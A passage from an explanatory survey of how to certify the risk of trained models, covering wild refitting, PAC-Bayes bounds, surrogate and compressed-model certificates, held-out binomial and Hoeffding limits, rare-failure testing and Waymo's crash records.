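In 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi described this as the first random-design result for wild refitting, to the best of their knowledge. This is consistent with the results in their earlier paper on Bregman losses, whose theorems cover only the fixed design and whose closing discussion lists the random design as an open question. It is inconsistent with that paper's abstract, where they claim guarantees for both designs. They also make the same claim to be first in that paper's introduction.

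### The 2026 experiments

Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the method on four simulated problems so they could compare its output with the true excess risk. All four use squared loss.

| Model | What it had to learn | Noise | Training cases | Rounds (K) | Values of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | A sine wave, one input | Normal, SD 0.2 | 500 to 4,000 | 30 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Random forest | A step function, one input | Normal, SD 0.15 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 20 | 0.05 to 0.4 |
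| Five-layer Transformer | A complicated function of five inputs | Normal, SD 0.2 | 2,000 to 8,000 | 10 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Network with five hidden layers | A non-linear function of five inputs | Heavy-tailed | 2,000 to 8,000 | 10 | 0.05 to 1 |

They report that the wild optimism tracks the true excess risk closely in all four problems when ρ is well chosen. The Transformer result is the most interesting for deep learning because modern language models use that architecture. But this Transformer was tiny, with an internal width of 32, and each refit used at most 219 cases.

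The graphs show only W, which the paper calls the "pure wild-optimism bound", and leave out the pilot error, the deviation terms and the factor 4c. Hu and Simchi-Levi also tried several values of ρ in each problem and compared the results with the true excess risk. In the theory, W never falls as ρ rises, so a wide enough range of ρ will usually include a value that brings W close to the true excess risk, even if nothing in the data identifies that value. The experiments show that W can be a good estimate, but they do not test the certificate.

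The missing terms are large. In the first problem, K is 30. For 95% confidence overall, δ has to be 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The inputs are uniform, so c = 1. Suppose that r is 0.05, which would be a good fit, and that τ is 0.6, three standard deviations of the noise. Then

S = 32 × 0.05 × 0.6 × √(ln 3,600) / √30 ≈ 0.50

Multiplied by 4, this adds 2.0 to the bound. The excess risk at the training inputs is at most r² = 0.0025, and this term is 800 times that limit. Reducing the term to 0.0025 would take about 53 million rounds of refitting. The sine wave has a mean square of 0.5, so a model that always predicted 0 would have an excess risk of 0.5, a quarter of what the term adds.

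Even these inputs are favorable. The theorem requires bounded noise, but normal noise has no upper limit, and about 11 of 4,000 values would exceed 0.6. If the analyst had to compute the radius r, it would be at least 2.0 instead of 0.05. With 4,000 cases and τ = 0.6, the terms in the paper's formula that depend only on τ, n and the confidence level add up to at least that much, regardless of the refits' results. For comparison, a model that always predicts 0 is only 0.71 away from the sine wave. With r = 2.0, the subsampling term would add about 80 to the bound instead of 2.

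The theorem also applies only when n is large enough. At this confidence level and with uniform inputs, the paper's condition requires at least 700 cases in each subsample, but the largest subsample in the first problem had 144.

### The conditions in deep learning practice

The method does not require a measure of the model class's complexity, and Hu and Simchi-Levi call their guarantees "model-free". However, the theorems assume conditions on the class, the training procedure and the data that deep learning often does not meet.

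One assumption is that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss. Deep learning software usually stops well before that, often deliberately, and different random starting weights can lead to different models. A refit that stops early may follow the artificial noise less closely than some other function in the class would at the same distance. The wild optimism is then too low, which is an error in the unsafe direction. Since the original model also stopped early, it might be possible to prove a different theorem about the training procedure as people actually run it, but the existing proofs rely on exact minimisation. The theory also doesn't cover the second of the four experiments, which uses a random forest, because a random forest does not minimise squared error over a fixed class.

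Networks that fit their training data perfectly cause a more basic problem. All their residuals are zero, so the new outcomes equal the old predictions, and the refit can reproduce the original model. The wild optimism is then zero for every ρ, although the network has fit all of the noise and its true optimism is as large as the noise variance. An analyst who looked only at the wild optimism would wrongly conclude that the network had fit none of the noise. The theorem does not apply in this case because no choice of ρ moves the refit to the required distance.

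A separate pilot model with non-zero residuals would solve this problem, and Wainwright's theorem allows one. Hu and Simchi-Levi say that the trained model can serve as its own pilot if no other is available. They also prove that the wild optimism terms bound the pilot error for two very flexible classes of functions. But functions in those classes can pass through every training point, so exact training makes the residuals and the wild optimism zero while the pilot error stays large. The result therefore seems to require a pilot trained on other data, which would remove part of the method's main advantage.

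Networks of a fixed size also do not form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks does not generally give a function that another network of the same size can represent. Wainwright's first theorem and the 2026 bound do not need a convex class, but both papers use convexity in the practical method for finding r. *Perturbing the Derivative* assumes convexity throughout. Wainwright points out that some non-convex classes behave well near the solution. This might eventually help with networks, but someone would have to prove that the network in question behaves this way.

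The 2026 paper assumes that the class contains f⋆, which is plausible for a large network in a simulation. Nobody can check this assumption with real patients. If it is false, the empirical excess risk may be positive, so the analyst can no longer drop that term.

The density ratio c is harder to defend. The theorem places the inputs in a box and requires their density to be above some positive number everywhere in it. Real data rarely fill the box. For example, almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, which a hospital scan never does. The lowest density is then effectively zero, which makes the bound infinite. Even a density that stays between one-tenth and ten times the uniform density gives c = 100, which multiplies the bracket by 400. Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a patient smokes, have no density, so they can't meet the theorem's requirement.

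The Fourier condition seems milder, and Hu and Simchi-Levi describe it that way, but with two or more inputs it rules out even a prediction that rises in proportion to one of them. Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of waves, and the condition requires the strength of the waves to fall at least as fast as 1/|k|^v as the frequency k rises, where v is greater than d/2 for d inputs. With one input, this allows functions with jumps. The proportional prediction fails with more inputs because the waves repeat at the edges of the box, so they have to reproduce a jump from the highest value back to the lowest. Their strength then falls only as 1/|k|, which makes v equal to 1, but v has to be greater than 1 for two inputs and greater than 2.5 for five.

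The true function in the Transformer experiment contains a jump in one of its five inputs, so it fails the condition in the same way. The paper's result for Transformers guarantees a decay of 1/|k|, which is enough only for a single input. The multivariate theorem therefore does not cover the experiment that most resembles modern deep learning, and it would not cover a hospital model with dozens of inputs unless someone weakened the condition.

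Hu and Simchi-Levi acknowledge several of these limits. They call the dependence on the density ratio and the number of inputs a "genuine weakness", and they list the manual choice of ρ, the Fourier condition and the need for the full training data as open problems. Their paper on Bregman losses adds that researchers still need to test wild refitting on real trained models and rigorously bound the pilot error.

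### Who can refit a model

All these papers describe the method as needing only "black-box access", which could mislead a hospital or a regulator. They mean access to the training procedure, which the analyst must be able to rerun on outcomes of their choosing but need not understand. Someone who buys a finished model can usually enter a patient's record and read the prediction, but cannot retrain the model and may never see its training data. Such a buyer cannot use wild refitting but can still test the model on their own labelled cases.

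For a commercial model, the developer would normally have to produce the certificate. An outside reviewer would need the training inputs and outcomes, the training code and enough computing power to repeat the refits in order to check it. The reviewer would also have to check the choice of ρ and the random signs, since the developer could have tried many of each.

For large language models, Hu and Simchi-Levi compare their small refits to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which costs far less than the original training. But their theorem requires the refits to use the same procedure that produced the model. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already reflect the original data, so it is a different procedure from training a new model on a small sample. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on its own records could treat the starting weights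 as fixed and refit only the fine-tuning stage. That would be a more natural use of the method because the hospital has both the data and the means to retrain, though the other conditions would still apply.

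## Bounding total risk from the training data

Wild refitting bounds excess risk, but most other certificates that use the training data bound total risk, which is usually what a hospital needs to know. PAC-Bayes bounds are the best developed of these. They require independent cases and a bounded loss but assume nothing about the regression function or how training works. However, they usually cover a randomised or compressed version of a network instead of the network someone wants to use.

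### The PAC-Bayes inequality

The earlier formula for M candidate models, √(ln(M/δ)/2n), divides the failure probability δ equally among them, but an analyst can give a promising model h a larger share, P(h). The penalty for choosing that model is then ln(1/P(h)) instead of ln M. The shares must add up to 1, and the analyst must fix them before seeing the data. Otherwise the analyst could give all of δ to whichever model came out best, and the bound would include no penalty for the search.

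PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to networks whose weights can take any value. The shares become a prior P, a probability distribution over weights. Unlike the prior in a Bayesian calculation, P doesn't have to be a reasonable belief, because a poor choice makes the bound loose but not false. Training produces a posterior Q, a second distribution over weights, typically centred on the trained weights. The bound covers a randomised model that draws new weights from Q for each prediction.

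García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state the standard version, which John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced and Andreas Maurer improved. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of independent cases that the bound uses, at least 8.
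- R̂(Q) is the average loss on those cases of models drawn from Q, and R(Q) is their average risk. The loss must lie between 0 and 1.
- KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q moves away from P.
- kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures the same kind of distance between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q.

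The proof depends on choosing the prior P before seeing the data. For a single model chosen before the data, the average of exp(n × kl(R̂‖R)) over possible data sets is at most 2√n. Since P does not depend on the data, the same limit applies when we also average over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P for the actual data set exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. To move from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that the average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this to n × kl(R̂‖R) and using the convexity of kl gives the inequality. This step works for every Q, so training can use all n cases to choose Q.

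If Q puts all its probability on one model h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), which equals ln M when P gives each of M models equal probability. But a continuous prior gives any exact setting of the weights a probability of zero, which makes the KL infinite. To get a finite bound, the analyst has to add noise to the weights or restrict them to a finite set of values.

### A worked example

Suppose n is 60,000, the randomised network is wrong on 2% of the training cases, the KL is 1,000 and δ is 5%. The right-hand side of the inequality is then

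(1,000 + 9.2) / 60,000 = 0.0168

The risk bound is the largest q for which kl(0.02‖q) is at most 0.0168. There is no simple formula for q, but a numerical search gives about 5.7%.

Many papers use a simpler form. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(p‖q) is at least 2(q − p)², which leads to

R(Q) ≤ 2% + √(0.0168/2) = 2% + 9.2% = 11.2%

The network and the data are the same, so the additional 5.5 points come entirely from Pinsker's inequality, which is accurate for error rates near 50% but loose for low ones. García-Pérez and colleagues prove a better formula, R̂ + K + √(2R̂K), where K is the right-hand side. It gives 6.3% here. A formula is useful because developers can train the network to minimise the bound itself.

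Almost all of the margin comes from the KL. If the KL were zero, the bound would be 2.3%, and if it were 10,000, the bound would be 21%. For normally distributed weights with the same standard deviation σ in the prior and the posterior, the KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². In a network with a million weights and σ = 0.03, the KL is 556 if training moves each weight by 0.001. If training moves each weight by 0.01, the KL is 55,600 and the bound in the example rises to about 65%. A larger σ reduces the KL, but the added noise may also make the predictions worse.

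A prior can give the good networks a total probability of only about 10⁻⁴³⁴ and still allow a KL of 1,000, because restricting a prior to a group of models with total probability m gives a KL of ln(1/m). A bound of 2.5% would need a KL of about 24, which corresponds to a prior probability of roughly one in 20 billion. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, 2025) shows that for many PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much probability the prior gives to each level of risk. A tight bound therefore requires a prior that already favours accurate networks.

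### Early results

Dziugaite and Roy revived interest in these bounds in 2017 with a limit of about 17% for a randomised MNIST classifier whose test error was about 2.5%. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2020) reduced the limit on MNIST to 2.79%, for a classifier with a test error of 2.02%. In 2024, Lotfi et al. published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, after compressing the models heavily. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Than and Phan note that this compression was sometimes restrictive enough to produce low-quality models.

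### Learning the prior

The usual way to get a good prior is to train one. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) describes the procedure. The analyst trains a network on part of the data, centres the prior on its weights, and computes the certificate from the remaining cases. The certificate is valid because the prior does not depend on the cases that enter the bound, although n now counts only those cases. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues compared different amounts of data for training the prior on six data sets and found that the best amount may depend on the data set.

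Learned priors give much tighter bounds, partly because the method becomes similar to testing on held-out data. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a prior for CIFAR-10 on 60% or 70% of the training set. The final KL averaged only 1.6, compared with about 10 for the term ln(2√n/δ) in their setting, so the remaining images had barely changed the network. Their certificate of 14.0% is therefore close to what they would have got by training on the first group of images and testing on the second. García-Pérez and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier CIFAR-10 results. They leave learned priors out of their own paper because on harder tasks the approach becomes "equivalent to a train-test split pipeline".

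*Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (NeurIPS 2025) aims to avoid the split by using a "localized" prior, which concentrates near the weights favoured by standard training. The certificates are typically within three percentage points of the test error at ImageNet scale (over a million training images), which would be a large improvement on most bounds for trained networks. However, a prior that depends on the certifying cases invalidates the second step of the proof unless the bound also accounts for that dependence. Anyone relying on such a certificate should therefore check how the prior's location was chosen.

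### Compressing the model

If the weights can take only finitely many values, a single network can have a positive prior probability and a finite KL. A natural prior assigns a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ to a model that takes b bits to describe. Each bit then adds about 0.69 to the KL, and recording the length of the description adds a small amount more. A KL of 1,000 corresponds to about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, which is too small for a useful image classifier but can hold a small change to an existing network.

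Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use this fact to certify language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They freeze the weights of five existing judges, which have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and train an adaptor, a small set of adjustments to the frozen model. The frozen weights add nothing to the KL because they were fixed before the certification data arrived. In the smallest version for a judge with 8 billion parameters, the adjustments take 64 bits, and a scale factor shared by all layers takes another 16.

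On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled prompts and responses, the certified error rates range from 16.9% to 22.6% at 95% confidence. The smallest type of adaptor gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of judge, data set and loss. Standard adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and their bounds were all vacuous. Even 0.8 million bits come to a KL of 1.8 per labelled case, compared with 0.017 in the worked example.

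The bound still depends on the number of training cases. Suppose an 80-bit adaptor produces a judge that is wrong on 10% of its training cases. With the 300,567 cases in BeaverTails, the bound on its total risk is about 10.7%. With the 792 cases in Egida, the smallest of the four data sets that Lamb and colleagues used, it is about 27%.

These certificates use the same cases for training and certification, without a hidden test set, which is possible because an 80-bit adaptor can memorise very little of its training data. The frozen judge, however, has billions of weights, and the proof requires it to be independent of the certification cases. If its developers had trained it on some of the same public data, the certificate would be invalid, and an outsider may be unable to find out whether they did.

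### Certifying a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues leave the target network unchanged and certify a second network, called the surrogate. Wherever the target is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. Hence

risk of target ≤ risk of surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires no labels. The analyst only needs to run both networks on new inputs from the same population and compute an upper confidence limit on how often their answers differ.

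The target for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8%. The bound on its error was 28.1% using a PAC-Bayes surrogate certified at 14.0%, and 35.1% using a compressed surrogate certified at 20.2%. Disagreement between the surrogate and the target added about 14 points to the first bound and 15 to the second. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

More unlabelled images would not have helped much. The bound is the sum of the surrogate's own risk and its disagreement with the target, so the surrogate's extra errors count twice. The compressed surrogate was wrong on 15.0% of the test images, about 9 points more than the target, and two networks whose error rates differ by 9 points must disagree on at least 9% of cases. The sum therefore could not have fallen below about 24%, even with unlimited data.

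Bazinet and colleagues got the tightest bound, 17.4%, from the simplest surrogate, a network they trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest. They point out that this is a test-set bound, so it includes no penalty for the surrogate's complexity. The compressed surrogate also got most of its accuracy from half of the training images, which were not used to compute its bound. The adaptor trained on the other images took about 30 bytes and improved the network only marginally, if at all.

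Göring and colleagues' bound of 12.4% for a ResNet-50 has a similar structure. They divide the labelled images into five parts and train a separate network without each part. On the images left out of training, they test a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the training images closest to it in the network's representation. This classifier was wrong on 5.7% of the images and disagreed with the network it was built from on 1.8%. That network disagreed with the final one, trained on all the images, on 1.2% of a separate unlabelled set. The three rates add up to 8.7%, and allowances for chance raise the bound to 12.4%. The final network's test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the bound was 44.6% and the test error 19.4%.

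Göring and colleagues also report much lower bounds for a different kind of model, a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares images using DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. They use about 80% of the labelled images as references and the rest to test the classifier, without training a network on the target task. The classifier was wrong on 0.9% of the held-out CIFAR-10 images and 20.9% of the held-out ImageNet validation images, which gives bounds of 1.4% and 23.1%. These bounds come entirely from the held-out images and apply to this classifier but not to any other built on DINOv2.

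### Thirty unmodified ImageNet networks

Than and Phan's bound appears to avoid both surrogates and compression. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions, count the training cases in each, and use the counts to calculate a margin that they add to the training error. They applied the method to 30 publicly available networks trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, and every bound was non-vacuous at 95% confidence.

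ConvNeXt Large, for example, is wrong on 3.8% of the training images and 15.6% of the test images. The bound is 40.5% with randomly placed regions, 35.8% with regions that depend on image features from a pretrained ResNet-18, and 30.3% with regions made by clustering the ImageNet validation images.

The 30.3% bound requires images from outside the training set, so it isn't a certificate from the training data alone. The theorem allows this because it only requires the regions to be independent of the model and the training set. But someone who also had the labels of the validation images could test the network on them directly, which would give a bound of about 16%. The regions based on ResNet-18 are harder to justify. If that network learned from the same training images, as the standard version did, the regions are not independent of the training set.

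A more serious problem with all three bounds is that their margins do not depend on the network. The margins for ConvNeXt Large are 36.7, 32.0 and 26.5 points, and they are the same for the other networks, apart from some RegNet and ViT entries that seem to be out of order. A program that stores every training image with its label and gives a wrong answer for any other image would have zero training error. The theorem would therefore cap its risk at 36.7%, but its true risk is essentially 100%.

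The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because it is meant to cover models that depend on the training set. The proof seems to go wrong where it holds the trained model fixed while treating the training cases as fresh random draws. If the model really were fixed in advance, the regions would be unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality with 1.28 million cases gives a margin of only 0.1 points. All 30 networks have test errors below their bounds, but they were already known to perform well on new images, and the method would not detect a network that had merely memorised its training set.

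### The certified model and the deployed model

The remaining bounds differ in which model they cover and where their evidence comes from.

| Source | Task | Model covered | Test error | Bound | Confidence | Labelled cases used for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Unmodified ResNet-18, through a surrogate trained on a random subset | 5.8% | 17.4% | 99% | Held out from the surrogate |
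| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | The same network, through a PAC-Bayes surrogate | 5.8% | 28.1% | 99% | Held out from the surrogate's prior |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Unmodified ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 95% | Held out from a partial network |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet | Nearest-neighbour classifier on DINOv2 features | 20.9% | 23.1% | 95% | Held out |
| Lamb and colleagues | BeaverTails | Language-model judges with compressed adaptors | 2.1 to 6.7 points above standard adaptors | 16.9% to 22.6% | 95% | Training cases |

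A hospital could use the randomised network that a PAC-Bayes bound covers, but the network's weights change with every prediction, so two identical scans might get different answers. The noise can also lower accuracy. When Göring and colleagues added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of an ordinary ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%. Networks trained with noise should tolerate it better.

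Most users would prefer to switch off the noise and use the network with the central weights. It is often more accurate than the randomised network, but the bound does not cover it. *When Does a Low-Rank Bayesian Neural Network Certify Its Deterministic Center?* (2026) gives conditions, for one family of networks, under which a certificate also covers the central network. These conditions limit the noise in the posterior, and the resulting bound depends on the margin by which the central network's chosen answer outscores the alternatives.

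Keeping a single random draw is no safer, because an average risk of 5.7% is compatible with one draw in ten being wrong 57% of the time. Separate "de-randomization" bounds exist for this case. A majority vote over all the draws is easier to bound. The vote can be wrong only when at least half of the draws are wrong, so its risk is at most twice the average, or 11.4% in the worked example.

With compression, the simplest solution is to deploy the compressed model, as Lamb and colleagues propose. The certificate then applies directly. On BeaverTails, the compressed model's error rate is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with a standard adaptor, so a user must choose between a certified model and one that is probably more accurate. Most of this increase comes from the adaptor's small size rather than from rounding its weights.

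Developers may change a model after certification, for example by rounding the weights to make it run faster. The disagreement method can bound the resulting change in error rate. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. With 4 bits per weight, they could guarantee that the error rate had changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. This works even if neither version has a useful certificate of its own. A hospital could check a software update this way, using unlabelled records from its own patients, but it would learn only how much worse the new version might be than the old one.

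A certificate can also lapse when the certified model has not changed. The judges' certificates assume that the model producing the responses keeps the same weights, settings and system prompt (its standing instructions), and that users keep sending the same mix of prompts. If a developer updates the model producing the responses, someone has to collect new labelled responses and recompute the judge's certificate.

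## Testing on held-out data

Testing a finished model on labelled cases not used to train or choose it also yields a certificate. This certificate bounds total risk, covers the exact model to be used, and has a much shorter proof than refitting or PAC-Bayes bounds. The tester only needs to see the model's predictions.

### The exact binomial limit

Suppose a tester runs a model on n independent cases and counts k errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of k errors or fewer is

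Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

The chance that a model makes at most the observed number of errors on the test set falls as its true error rate p rises. The exact binomial limit is the largest p at which this chance is still at least δ. For 30 errors in 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the limit is about 4.05%. A model with a true error rate of 5% would make 30 or fewer errors only about 0.1% of the time.

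By definition, the limit falls below the true error rate R only when the error count is so low that a model with rate R would have a probability below δ of making that few errors. The limit therefore falls below R with probability below δ. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) describes this limit as tight among test-set bounds when each loss is either 0 or 1.

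### The Hoeffding limit

Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1, including graded costs. Write R̂ for the average loss on the test cases. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

Pr( R − R̂ ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−λnt) × E[ e^(λn(R − R̂)) ] ≤ e^(−λnt + nλ²/8)

The second step uses a lemma of Hoeffding's, that each independent case multiplies the expectation by at most e^(λ²/8). Setting λ = 4t makes the right-hand side as small as possible, e^(−2nt²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

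R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 30 errors in 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3% + 3.9% = 6.9% on the error rate. If a regulator requires an error rate of at most 5%, the model fails under this limit but passes under the one from the exact binomial formula, although both limits hold with 95% confidence.

The difference arises because Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest possible variance, which a 0–1 loss has only when the error rate is 50%. At an error rate of 3%, the variance is about an eighth as large. With 3% of cases wrong, the exact limit drops below 5% after about 370 cases, and Hoeffding's after about 3,750. The Chernoff limit is a compromise that also works for graded losses. It is the largest R for which kl(R̂‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, which is 4.5% here.

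The lowest of several bounds usually doesn't hold with the stated probability. These three are an exception because the exact limit is never higher than the Chernoff limit, which is never higher than Hoeffding's. A regulator should still name the formula in advance, since a developer who expects the Hoeffding limit will plan a much larger test than the exact limit requires.

### Rare failures

If a model makes no errors, the exact limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. For small p, the number of cases required is therefore

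n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so certifying an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. With one error, certifying the one-in-a-thousand rate takes about 4,700 cases, and with two it takes about 6,300. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of error-free cases needed by only 2.3.

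A test of this size also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, gets through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs either a model with an error rate far below the limit or a larger test that allows some errors.

Engineers faced this problem long before deep learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement that flight software have a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such software would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Observing one failure would therefore take an average of over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

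They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs. They fitted one such model to published data on six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that a tester can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. The exception may not cover a network that reads hospital scans. A computer can run the network on thousands of archived scans in an hour, but somebody also has to establish the right answer for each scan, and for rare diseases that is usually the slow part.

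### Why other certificates cannot escape this scale

The zero-failure rule applies to any upper bound on the failure rate calculated from held-out data. Suppose one case in a billion is of a rare kind that the model always gets wrong. A sample of a million cases contains none of them 99.9% of the time. The data then look the same as data from a population without the rare kind, so any calculation gives the same bound for both populations. If that bound is below one in a billion, it is wrong for the population with the rare kind 99.9% of the time. To certify a failure rate below p with at most a probability δ of being wrong, the sample size n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the zero-failure rule.

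Bounds computed from training data have the same problem, since a model trained without the rare kind of case may have learned nothing about it. In practice, these bounds also need more cases than a test does. Even with no training errors and a KL divergence of zero, the PAC-Bayes inequality needs about 8,200 cases to certify an error rate of one in a thousand.

A certificate can do better only with an assumption that connects the rare cases to the common ones or to evidence from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reviewed the candidate assumptions in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They start with an observer who has no prior knowledge of a system and sees it run for some period without failure. The observer can give only even odds that it will run that long again without failure. To support a median of a billion hours until the next failure, the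 observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours.

A developer's good record adds only limited evidence that a new system will meet its target. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. Taking a vote among several independently written versions helps less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, because some inputs are hard for every version. The same concern applies to a vote among neural networks, especially if they learned from the same data. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the system and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence helps, but not dramatically.

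Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limits on what anyone can show depend on the system and the evidence available. They reject some readers' view that the 1993 paper set a fixed numerical ceiling. They also note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy, rather than whether there are enough cases. For example, three billion simulated miles can certify a driving system's failure rate only in the simulator.

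### Operating records

Deployment can supply far more cases than any test. The largest such record for a system built on deep learning comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which reported on 271 million driverless miles in September 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the company would expect of human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82% according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

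These two figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. If crashes occur independently, the 95% upper limit for a count of 185 is about 209, so allowing for chance alone lowers the estimated reduction in crashes only from 82% to about 80%. This estimate doesn't require understanding the cars' networks, and for an opaque system it is much stronger evidence than any published certificate from training data.

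The estimate for human drivers is the weaker part, though the calculation above treats it as exact. Loupia cautions that the results depend on the method of comparison. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The gap between this percentage and Waymo's own is far larger than the two points that chance explains in Waymo's figure, but the two need not conflict, because they cover different mileage and may count different crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

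The record also leaves several quantities without a useful bound:

- **Deaths.** Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, that showing a car to be no more deadly than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. Even a record of 271 million miles with no deaths would fall just short.
- **Individual places.** An average over cities does not bound the rate in any one of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.
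- **The next software version.** The miles belong to the versions that drove them, and an update can introduce new faults.
- **The networks themselves.** The crash rate describes the whole service, including its maps, sensors and operating rules. It does not bound the error rate of any network inside the car or its excess risk.

An operating record also arrives too late for the first decision to use a system. It can support expanding a service that already runs.

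### Small data sets

Held-out tests work worst when labels are scarce, because every case held back leaves one fewer for training. Foong and colleagues asked how tight PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds could be made for data sets of about 30 to 60 cases, given unlimited resources.

Each of their tasks was to label points on a line as positive or negative. They generated the true labels by drawing a random smooth curve and checking whether it was above or below a threshold at each point. They then trained a neural network that takes a whole data set as input and returns a classifier. They trained it on 80,000 such tasks to minimize the average bound, with a separate version for each type of bound. For the PAC-Bayes versions, the network also learned to choose the prior from part of the data.

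Foong and colleagues also optimised the form of the bound. A more general theorem allows any convex function in place of the kl in the PAC-Bayes inequality, with a different constant, and they used another small network to search for the best function. They evaluated everything on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence, varying the share of data used for training or for the prior from zero to 80%.

With 30 cases, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test bound, but the exact binomial test bound was tighter than both. It was tightest with 12 cases used for training and 18 for testing. The choice of formula matters a lot with so few cases. With one error in 18, the upper limit on the error rate at 90% confidence is 20% using the exact binomial formula and 24% using Chernoff.

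Their theory helps to explain the result. They prove that no choice of convex function can give a tighter bound, on average, than the standard inequality would without its ln(2√n) term. If the posterior equals the prior, even that ideal version is only as tight as the Chernoff limit, which is looser than the exact one. PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind therefore start out looser than the exact limit and can make up the difference only through better use of the data.

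PAC-Bayes did, however, produce better classifiers. They learned from all 30 cases, and the classifiers trained for the test bound with the 12–18 split had about twice their true risk. A hospital with 30 labelled cases would therefore get the best certificate from the test bound but a better model from PAC-Bayes. The experiment also favours both methods unrealistically, since no hospital has 80,000 similar tasks on which to tune its bound.

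### Later comparisons

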